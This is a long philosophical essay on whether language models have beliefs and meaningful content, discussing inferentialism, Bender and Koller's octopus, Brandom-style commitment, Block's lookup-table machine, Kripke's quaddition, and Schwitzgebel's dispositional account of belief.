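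An inferentialist who thinks only some inferences fix meaning can reply that this one doesn't. That rattling snakes are dangerous is a fact about snakes, and someone could understand the phrase without knowing it. An inferentialist who counts every inference needs another answer. Block suggests that the role of "snake" should include its role in sentences where it occurs next to "rattling". The meaning of a word could then be the set of all inferences to and from sentences that contain it. This satisfies the requirement, but only trivially, because each word's meaning already includes the inferences for every combination it occurs in. Block accepts that this doesn't describe how people understand sentences, and thinks that explaining how they do is a job for psychologists.

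Hlobil and Brandom's formal theory gives this answer more structure. The premissory role of "This rattles" includes what that sentence implies together with other premises, such as "This is a snake". The theory therefore has a rule for computing the role of "This rattles and is a snake" from the roles of the two shorter sentences, and similar rules for "or", "not" and "if". According to Hlobil, Jaroslav Peregrin used a version of this semantics in 2025 to argue that inferential roles are compositional.

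That deals with "rattling snake" if the phrase means a snake that rattles. "Fake barrier" is harder, since it doesn't mean "barrier that is fake" in the way that "red barrier" means "barrier that is red". The reply also works only because each role contains so much, so anyone who relies on it must answer the objection from holism without restricting which inferences count.

### What a role is about

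A belief about a bridge concerns a particular thing in the world, and inferences alone probably can't determine which thing. Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) describes a teenager on Earth and her exact duplicate on another planet, Twin Earth. Each thinks "Michael Jackson struts". The two make the same inferences, but they are thinking about different people. The star on Twin Earth can't strut and uses a stuntman, so the thought is true on Earth and false on Twin Earth, although nothing in the girls' heads differs. Hilary Putnam had earlier made the same point by imagining a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves just like water.

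Murzi and Steinberger observe that appealing to a whole community's inferences doesn't obviously help, because everyone on Twin Earth could make the same inferences as everyone here.

Block responds that meaning has two factors. One is the inferential role inside the thinker, and the other is what her words refer to, which might depend on causes in her surroundings. The inferential role often matters more for explaining action. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps out of the way. But if he has forgotten who he is, he might think "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" and stand still, even though both thoughts attribute the same danger to the same man.

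Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two factors, inferential role and truth conditions. For example, why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true exactly when 3 is a prime number? Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whatever they think meaning is. He is right, but he offers the two factors as an account of meaning, so it is fair to ask him why some combinations make no sense.

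Harman avoids the question by having only one factor. His roles include a thinker's relations to things around her, so the two teenagers' thoughts have different roles. Block later argued that the two approaches don't differ in substance. Both need an account of how a state connects to one object and not to another, and patterns of inference inside the head don't supply it.

For the driver, the two parts of the problem affect different things. Suppose she has a duplicate in a duplicate town, where the sign is a prank and the bridge is open. Both read the same words, draw the same conclusions and take the tunnel, and what they have in common explains why they take it. But only the bridge in the driver's own town affects whether she is right that it is closed and whether the tunnel was the better route for her.

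## Two objections to content in language models: contact with the world and responsibility for claims

The driver's belief is about the bridge in her own town partly because she has read the town's signs and driven on its roads. A language model trained only on text has had no such contact with bridges, though it can draw many of the same conclusions about them. Some philosophers and linguists argue that this skill in inference doesn't give a model any states with content. One argument is that models have no contact with the things words are about. Another is that models can't be responsible for what they claim.

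### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known version of the argument from contact. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out what they are related to.
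4. So such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

The octopus example is meant to support the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

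The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" occurs in much the same contexts as "mango", and "rope" in much the same contexts as "nail", so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

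Part of this argument is a prediction that a system trained on text will eventually respond in ways that reveal its lack of understanding. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction now looks wrong, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and about devices that nobody has built before. But this doesn't refute the argument, because chatbots are trained on far more than two people's small talk, and many are trained on more than text. Bender and Koller also hold that the octopus wouldn't understand A even if she never became suspicious, and good conversation can't disprove that claim.

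Bender and Koller give a more constrained example, in which a model learns from all the Java programs on a public website but never sees what any of them does when it runs. They say it would be absurd to expect the model to give a program's output. Colleagues objected that such code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. It isn't clear why developers would need to do this. A test might state that a function should turn 7 into 14. Training rewards the model for predicting the 14, and over many tests the most reliable way to do that is to work out what the function does.

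Ordinary text also contains records of the things described elsewhere in it, such as tide tables and lists of road closures. However, unlike a bridge, a program's output can itself appear in the text.

### What text reveals about its sources

On some theories, a state represents cats only if cats cause it in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. These theories have to allow indirect connections anyway. For example, a fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the reading represents the storm even though the storm doesn't cause it.

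They also argue that a capable enough reader can form hypotheses about what produced a text, as scientists do about things too small to see. The octopus might work out that there are two correspondents, that they get hungry, and that heavy objects fall on them. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence of models doing this. The best evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks developed internal states whose arrangement matched what an ideal observer would believe about that process. This falls far short of showing that a model could learn about catapults from text, but it counts against the third premise as a general principle.

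*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) addresses the octopus example with a different kind of evidence. It reports that a language model and an image model, trained separately, can arrange their internal representations so similarly that a simple linear transformation nearly turns one arrangement into the other. This bears on another of Bender and Koller's tests, in which a system trained on English text and a huge pile of unlabelled photographs must say how many dogs are jumping in a new photograph. Bender and Koller think the training leaves out what the system needs. If the two arrangements match this well, the system may lack only a fairly simple way of lining them up. But a match in structure doesn't determine which particular things the words are about, since the driver's town and its duplicate also have the same structure.

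Finally, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the objection doesn't apply to models with inputs or outputs other than text. Gemini, for instance, processes images as well as text, and Google's PaLM-E controlled a robot arm that could pick out a bag of crisps on request. Bender and Koller themselves accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other data about the world.

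An AI agent can have contact with the world through text alone. When it asks a traffic service about the bridge, the reply it receives would have been different if the bridge had been open. The octopus could only listen in on other people's messages while it was learning, whereas the agent can ask about this particular bridge and ask again tomorrow. This connection also helps settle which bridge the agent's state is about, a question that inference alone left open. It doesn't show that the state is a belief, but lack of contact is no longer a good reason to deny that it is one.

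### Names for new things

Some researchers, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without believing or intending anything. Lederman and Mahowald call a version of this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the original did. They think the view can also explain why many new sentences are meaningful. The words inherit their meanings from the training text, and the model is sensitive to whether combinations of words are intelligible. "Plato was born in 1564" could therefore be meaningful, though false, even if nobody had written it before.

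Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from earlier uses. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts it has just created and describes the picture using those names.

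If models have no intentions, then someone else's intentions presumably give the names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The people who rated answers during training | Models without this training could probably do the task too. |
| The model's creators | Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. |
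| The person who wrote the prompt | A random generator could produce the same prompt by chance. |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather, people could learn from it, but the croak still wouldn't be an English word. |

The explanation is easy if the model itself has beliefs and intentions. An interpretationist holds that it has them if assuming so explains its behaviour well enough.

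A defender of the library view could reply that "Marion Starlight" just abbreviates a description, "whoever did all those things", and that the words in the description inherited their meanings in the usual way. English also has conventions for introducing names, which might work no matter who or what produces the sentence. So the coined names don't force us to attribute intentions to a model. They are still a problem for the argument from contact, because the drawing is part of the text the model is processing, so the model isn't cut off from it as the octopus is from coconuts.

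### Whether words need an intention behind them

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that meaning requires intentions but conclude that models' outputs have no meaning. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither.

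For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means the sporting kind of bat. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so what she said seems to depend on what she had in mind. The same point applies to all words, they argue, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages.

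These intentions don't have to be conscious or sophisticated. On their account, Sita has the intention if her thought that a flying mammal is stuck in the window explains why she says the sentence. The second premise then means that no thought with the right content explains what a model writes, which is very close to what someone who denies that models have beliefs is trying to prove. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, anyone who says that models lack communicative intentions is already sceptical about their beliefs and desires. Using the meaninglessness of outputs as evidence against belief would therefore be circular, unless something else supports the second premise.

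Hattiangadi and Schoubye do offer independent support for it:

- *A model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.* This is true only at the start. Later layers of the network adjust the numbers in the light of the surrounding words, so "bat" can have different activations in a text about caves and a text about cricket.
- *The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it can't tell that its numbers stand for words.* But a nerve cell can't tell whether the pulses reaching it began in the eye or the ear, and this doesn't stop people from knowing what they see.
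- *Developers train models only to predict tokens.* Representing the world might nevertheless be a good way to predict them.
- *A program chooses each token partly at random.* This is their best point. If "open" and "closed" are equally probable, a random number decides what the user reads about the bridge, and it would be strange to say that the model meant one of them. If "closed" has a probability of 99 per cent, chance has much less to do with it.

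None of this rules out an internal state that represents, for example, flying mammals and explains why the model writes "bat". Researchers would have to look for such a state in the model's activations.

Even if a language model's outputs were meaningless, it wouldn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to someone who reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script without knowing French. Her words may not mean anything when she says them, but she still has beliefs.

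Others deny that a speaker needs any such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and believes nothing else about him. Gödel actually proved it, but Lucy can still talk about Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also got the names they use from people. Following Saul Kripke, Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who names her pet aardvark "Napoleon" because she likes the sound is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor. The example shows that a new intention can break the link with earlier uses, but it is less clear that keeping the link requires an intention. If belonging to a community of speakers is enough, the question is what belonging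 requires.

### Owning a claim

For Brandom, it requires undertaking commitments that one can be asked to defend or withdraw. The argument against language models can be set out like this:

1. Claims have content because of a practice in which people hold one another to what they say.
2. To take part in the practice, a speaker must be bound by her claims. If a challenge succeeds, she loses her entitlement to the claim and has to go on accordingly.
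3. Language models aren't bound by what they write.
4. So nothing a model writes is a claim of its own, and its skill in inference doesn't give it states with content.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for signs of commitment in one November 2025 conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should be free to choose, that such companions can provide "genuine comfort" but also carry risks, and that regulation would be better than a ban.

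He then asked Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that these were serious concerns, but took them as reasons for stronger regulation and pointed out that governments regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that Claude didn't revise its appeal to free choice, even though manipulation makes choices less free. Claude also didn't explain why exploitation should call for regulation rather than a ban.

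Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged a "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said that a ban would become easier to defend. But it kept to phrases like "if the data showed" and never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what withdrawing the claim would involve without fully withdrawing it.

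This is a single conversation, and Muhammad's interpretation of the last answer is open to doubt. He stipulated the studies without producing any. Someone can reason from a stipulation without believing it, as the drill driver does, so "if the data showed" may have been the right response. A fairer test would be to give the model a real study and see whether it later relied on the claim about comfort again, for instance when a user asked it to draft advice for lonely people.

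Muhammad accepts that many people would have hedged in the same way, but he says that others can later hold a person to what she said, whereas nothing binds Claude. If that is the real objection, it depends little on the probes, because even if Claude had withdrawn its claim outright, it would not have been bound by the withdrawal.

Sambrotta (2026), in a commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", argues that models lack the required status. Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to fit it, and thinks that models only do the latter. Adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas training only adjusts a model to statistical patterns. Sambrotta also rejects the suggestion that models make assertions in an early, incomplete form, as small children do, and describes their outputs as "degenerate speech acts" that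 simulate assertion.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and says that being able to undertake commitments is a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, not a capability, so no behaviour could show that a model has it. In the same way, nobody becomes a judge just by reasoning like one. But the comparison shows a weakness in the argument. If a lawyer drafted a ruling the day before her appointment as a judge, the appointment would change the ruling's authority but not its content. An inferentialist can answer that the lawyer's words already have content from a practice she belongs to. That is true, but the inferentialist then has to explain why a model that learned its words from the same practice can't reason with that content.

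The argument also depends on Brandom's version of inferentialism. Harman would reject the first premise because he allows for thinkers who never speak to anyone. Brandom's standard excludes many animals as well as language models. Anyone who thinks a dog can believe that its owner is at the door needs a weaker standard, which a language model might also meet.

### Correction, training and liability

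Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think inferentialism suits language models well. Models learn inferences such as "it's an apple, so it's a fruit" directly from the way people use words, without being programmed with rules of logic. Arai and Tsugawa also think posttraining can supply norms, because they regard negative feedback from human raters as a form of sanction, which is how people enforce norms on one another.

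In the usual method, a second network called a reward model learns to score answers. If it gives the answer that a rater preferred a score of *w* and the other answer a score of *l*, its error is

−ln σ(*w* − *l*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The error is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The developers train the reward model to reduce this error, then train the language model to write answers that score well.

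The formula uses only the rater's preference between the two answers. She may have rejected the other one because it was false, rude or too long. A challenge in Brandom's sense is more specific, since the challenger questions the speaker's entitlement to a particular claim and asks for a reason. Feedback that identified the faulty claim and explained the fault would come closer to such a challenge. Another problem is that the correction changes how later instances answer, while nobody goes back to the instance that made the claim.

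Arai and Tsugawa themselves leave open whether models are rational in the way Brandom requires. They also note that perception helps fix content in his theory, so a model trained only on text doesn't fit it, though a model that takes images might. Contact with the world therefore matters for an inferentialist too.

Correction within a conversation is more promising. Suppose a model tells a user that a ferry takes cars, and the user shows it a timetable marked "foot passengers only". The model withdraws its claim and plans the rest of the journey without the ferry. Within that conversation, the withdrawal works much as a person's would. A new instance may make the same mistake, but a woman with severe amnesia might also repeat a claim she withdrew yesterday, and we wouldn't say that she had never asserted anything. However, if the model would drop a correct claim just as quickly because the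 user sounded annoyed, it is yielding to pressure rather than responding to evidence.

A company's liability for what its chatbot says is weaker evidence that the chatbot has beliefs. Suppose the ferry company's own chatbot gives a customer the wrong information, and the company has to pay for her wasted journey. Sambrotta rejects the idea that chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf, because usually no one can be identified as responsible for the content. Here the company is responsible, but that makes the commitment the company's rather than the chatbot's. The company might owe the same compensation for a misprinted timetable, which has no beliefs. Muhammad wants responsibility to stay with people and institutions that can be bound by what they say. That is a sensible way to decide who pays for a mistake, but it leaves open what is going on inside the chatbot.

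Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack. A system might, for example, keep a public record of its claims, check the record before making new ones, and lose permission to sell tickets if too many claims turned out to be false. This would protect customers however the system worked internally. But the system itself could be held responsible only if losing permission affected what it went on to claim and do. An investigator would then have to find out how it responds to evidence and what it does to avoid the penalty, which a functionalist would already want to know.

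## Whether a system could behave like a believer and not be one

Suppose a ticket-selling system withdrew its false claims and changed its plans to avoid a penalty. Dispositionalists who count only outward behaviour hold that the system has beliefs if it would respond like a believer in every situation that could arise. The best-known challenge to this view is an imaginary machine that gives all the right responses but doesn't seem to think.

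### A machine that looks up its replies

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), designed the machine for typed conversations of up to an hour. It works like this:

1. Programmers list every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
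2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that start with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that start with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having any thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. If the machine makes a good joke, one of the programmers thought of it.

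Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to belief. Suppose the judge mentions that the bridge is closed, then asks how best to get to town and whether the bakery across the river will be busy. The machine recommends the tunnel and predicts a quiet day. If the driver gave these answers, both would depend on the belief that the bridge is closed, and a change of mind about the bridge would alter both. The machine only matches the whole conversation so far against its list, so the programmers could have written a silly answer about the bakery without affecting its advice about the tunnel.

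An actor could also behave exactly like someone who believes that the bridge is closed, but she would need other beliefs and desires to do it, such as a wish to fool her audience. Block's machine has no beliefs or desires, so it challenges the claim that the right dispositions are enough to make something a believer at all.

Block extends the example beyond typing by imagining Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution, the number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in an hour. Programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence. A robot with such a list would see the "Bridge closed" sign and drive to the tunnel.

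Block considers the complaint that he is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning, and answers with the case of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we stop treating his games as evidence of genius, so intelligence in the ordinary sense already depends partly on how someone produces a performance. Block thinks that a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, and so copied no one, because what it does with the list is so simple. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so we needn't consider its inner workings.

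### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Suppose that a language has 10,000 words and a conversation is 100 words long, counting both sides. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible sequences is

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so storing the list at one sequence per atom would take 10^320 universes. A list of 20-word conversations would already use every atom in ours, since 10,000^20 = 10^80.

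Most of these sequences are nonsense, and the machine needs only one reply to each remark, but it needs a reply to anything the judge might type, including nonsense. If half of the 100 words are the judge's, there are 10,000^50 = 10^200 possibilities. Block suggests using Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, which would reduce the number to about 10^146. For an hour of conversation in ordinary English, counting both sides, he roughly estimates 10^1500.

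Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right. If someone defined a forged banknote as one that a bank could tell from a real one, a perfect forgery would be a counterexample even if nobody could make one. The judgement that the machine doesn't think depends on how simple its procedure is, and we can understand the procedure without picturing the list, even if our intuitions about a device larger than the universe may be unreliable.

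Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system must produce its sensible replies without this explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block makes two objections:

- The amendment concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside.
- It is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a reduced version of the machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human brains might not.

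The ambiguity seems fixable, for instance by limiting the system to roughly the resources of a brain. The concession is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief by behaviour alone.

The machine's size does matter when we try to find out what a real system believes. No real system can have a complete list, so one that converses well about anything for an hour must be doing something else, as language models are when they answer questions nobody has asked before. Good behaviour across many situations is therefore much better evidence of belief than Block's example might suggest. A short chat is weaker evidence because, as Block points out, many people would soon get bored and ramble, and a small list and a few tricks might do as well as they would.

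### Dispositions and the meaning of "plus"

Block's machine raises a doubt about whether having the right dispositions makes something a believer. Saul Kripke's problem about addition, set out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raises another, about whether a person's dispositions settle what she means and believes. Kripke presented the argument as it struck him when reading Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress that he didn't endorse it.

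The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a woman who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57, which we can sharpen to numbers of 57 or more. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quaddition:

- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*.
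- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

Every answer she has ever given fits quaddition as well as addition. She can't settle the matter by citing a rule she learned, such as "count the two heaps together", because the sceptic can give "count" a nonstandard meaning too.

A dispositionalist will say that she meant addition because she was disposed all along to answer 125. Kripke's sceptic has three replies:

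- *Her dispositions are finite.* Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Her dispositions then fit both functions.
- *She may be disposed to make mistakes.* Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fixed what he meant, 28 would be the right answer to his question.
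- *Dispositions concern what she would say, not what she should say.* If she means addition, 125 is the answer she ought to give, even if tiredness would lead her to give another. (Philosophers disagree about whether meaning really involves an "ought" of this kind.)

Simon Blackburn answered the first point by comparing people with a glass. The glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. The woman might likewise be disposed to give the sum of numbers she won't live to read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas she would need a vastly bigger brain to add such numbers. With a brain the size of the universe she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion now.

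Jared Warren (2020) tried to deal with mistakes by considering only normal situations, in which a speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. On his account, she means addition if she reliably gives the sum in such situations and the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are approaches zero as she answers more questions. The encyclopedia objects that she could still mean a deviant function and be reliably wrong about it. But Warren could fairly ask what would make a clear-headed person wrong every time, if nothing in her behaviour or training counted against her answers. The objection seems to assume that meaning is more than dispositions to answer, which is the point at issue. This reply is less convincing for numbers that nobody could ever add.

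Lewis treated quaddition as he treated "clopen". He argued that addition is the better candidate for what she means because it is the more natural function. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can apply to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others hold that we can't reduce meaning to anything that doesn't already involve it.

The problem isn't a reason to prefer representationalism. If the woman says that her brain contains an adding machine, the sceptic can ask what makes it an adding machine and not a quadding machine, since the machine is also finite and can go wrong. The problem applies equally to people, so it isn't a special reason to doubt that language models have beliefs.

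### Surface and depth

Block's machine differs from a person mainly in how it gets from the question to the answer. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that much of this process is irrelevant to belief. On his view, what someone believes depends entirely on her dispositions to behave, to have experiences, and to form conclusions and intentions. He thinks we can ultimately understand these conclusions and intentions, too, in terms of behaviour and experience. On this account, brain states and low-level mechanisms matter only because they produce these dispositions.

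Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* uses the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will probably say so, refuse to wear them and feel revolted when she sees them. But she might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor, which also fits the belief. The paper calls the cluster of dispositions we associate with a belief its stereotype. Nobody could list a stereotype completely, but people can usually tell what belongs in it.

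Schwitzgebel's practical argument concerns two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both act and feel as if plaid dungarees are hideous. Suppose we found that their minds work in very different ways and decided to say that Trina "believes" they are hideous while Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would still want a word for what the two have in common, because we rely on it to know which birthday presents to avoid. We would also use this word for new acquaintances, since we don't know how their minds work. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is this word, or should be.

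Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares beliefs to personality traits, which people can have to a greater or lesser degree. He describes slowly forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it easily, later he could only pick it out from similar names, and eventually he couldn't do that either. The belief didn't disappear at any one moment, and for a long time he was in between having it and not having it.

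Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation. The relation counts as believing because it obeys the generalisations psychologists find about how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives some of their examples. People acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when they meet evidence against them, and hold them more strongly over time if nothing disturbs them. This view can have surprising consequences. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum thinks that if someone tells you dogs are made of paper, you will believe it even after rejecting it, because your mind stores the representation and it starts to affect your thinking. On his view, you will also go on believing that they aren't.

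Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that their theory explains patterns of behaviour that a list of dispositions only describes. On their theory, a stored representation can cause behaviour. It can also explain why what people say usually matches what they believe, because speech and belief would draw on the same store. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody would define extraversion as having an inner switch set to "E" just to give extraverted behaviour a cause. The behaviour has some inner cause, but that cause needn't be part of what extraversion is.

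That is a good reply to the demand for an explanation, but it doesn't deal with Block's machine. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine isn't a full believer because it has no experiences. If it had the right ones, he would have to accept that it believed things, however it found its replies. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can deny that it believes because it has no multipurpose representation of the bridge.

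But Block's example supports only a modest requirement about a system's internal workings. He also describes Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out one very simple way of producing behaviour, but it doesn't require a system to produce behaviour the way humans do. A theory that makes discomfort at contrary evidence essential to belief sets a much stronger requirement.

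Shevlin thinks the dispute depends partly on what we want to explain, and he compares belief with vision. Light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and in insects respond to light with opposite electrical changes. A theory of vertebrate vision should include the vertebrate mechanism, but a theory of animal vision should not require it. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum may be right about human belief, in which case language models probably lack that kind of belief. But people and language models might still share something more general that deserves to be called belief.

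### Whether believing requires experience

Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account of belief because we care about it when we ask what someone believes. We want to know what a friend thinks of our new haircut, not just what she will say about it. A person who said that the bridge was closed while silently thinking that it was open would not clearly believe either claim. He concludes that a system with no experiences could at best be in between believing and not believing.

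Shevlin, by contrast, sets consciousness aside. Psychologists study unconscious attitudes and biases, and biologists give psychological explanations of what insects do without first deciding whether insects are conscious. This shows that we can investigate belief-like states without settling whether the system has experiences. It doesn't refute Schwitzgebel, though. A sleeping driver still believes that the bridge is closed, and she is still disposed to feel surprised if she wakes up and sees a bus on it. Schwitzgebel doubts that something with no such dispositions could fully believe anything.

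Schwitzgebel acknowledges that intuitions about such a case differ. The driver's feeling of surprise seems to add little to an explanation of why she took the tunnel. Someone who attributes beliefs mainly to explain actions therefore has less reason to require that feeling for belief than someone who wants to know what it is like to be the driver.

Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore proposes a second term, "belief\*", for a state that has the right behavioural dispositions, and the inferential ones definable in terms of them, whether or not it involves any experience. A language model believes\* that the bridge is closed, roughly, if

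- it consistently says so when someone asks
- it often says so when the fact is relevant to another question
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from it
- it commonly draws the conclusions that follow from it and from its other beliefs\*, when they matter to what it is writing
- all this is fairly stable unless the model receives contrary evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Its response first gave iron, then listed the elements in order and ended with cobalt as the answer. He judged that it probably had no belief\* on the matter, but that it did have one about the capital of France.

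Schwitzgebel's example of a nursing robot involves action. The robot left the pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. At pill time it rolls to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. We would naturally say that it thought the pills were there, and this explains where it went. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk, and that the word "belief" will change its meaning to cover such robots. He may well be right about how people will use the word, but changing its meaning wouldn't give the robot any experiences, so people who care about those would need another word for what it lacks.

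### Arguments that explain belief away

The case for belief\* depends on a model's behaviour. Some critics reply that the behaviour is unreliable, or that we can explain it without mentioning belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and colleagues, 2025) examines both replies and divides the second into two kinds. The table applies these replies to a model that has told a user that the bridge is closed.

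| Argument | Example | What follows if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The model then plans the user's trip over the bridge. | Belief is less likely. |
| Superfluity | Predicting text fully explains the answer. | The answer is no evidence of belief. |
| Exclusion | Believing requires a body or a history that the model lacks. | The model has no beliefs. |

Grzankowski and colleagues compare the robustness argument to a tutor's discovery. A student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, so the tutor suspects that he memorised the answers. How much a failure should lower our confidence depends on how often a system that really had the ability would fail. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that a model has some ability. She expects a model with the ability to fail a certain test 20 per cent of the time, and a model without it to fail 80 per cent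 of the time. If the model fails, her confidence should fall to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

If even models with the ability would fail half the time, her confidence should fall only to about 0.48.

Models can fail at simple questions for several reasons. They have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving it even to versions that said the mother had died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know that it was Noah's ark.

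These comparisons show that a few failures don't rule out an ability, but they help less in deciding whether a model has a particular belief. A representationalist would treat a plan to cross the bridge only as evidence that the model doesn't believe the bridge is closed, since the model may have the right internal state and fail to use it. Schwitzgebel holds that believing consists in a stable pattern of responses, so enough such failures would mean that the model didn't fully believe the bridge was closed.

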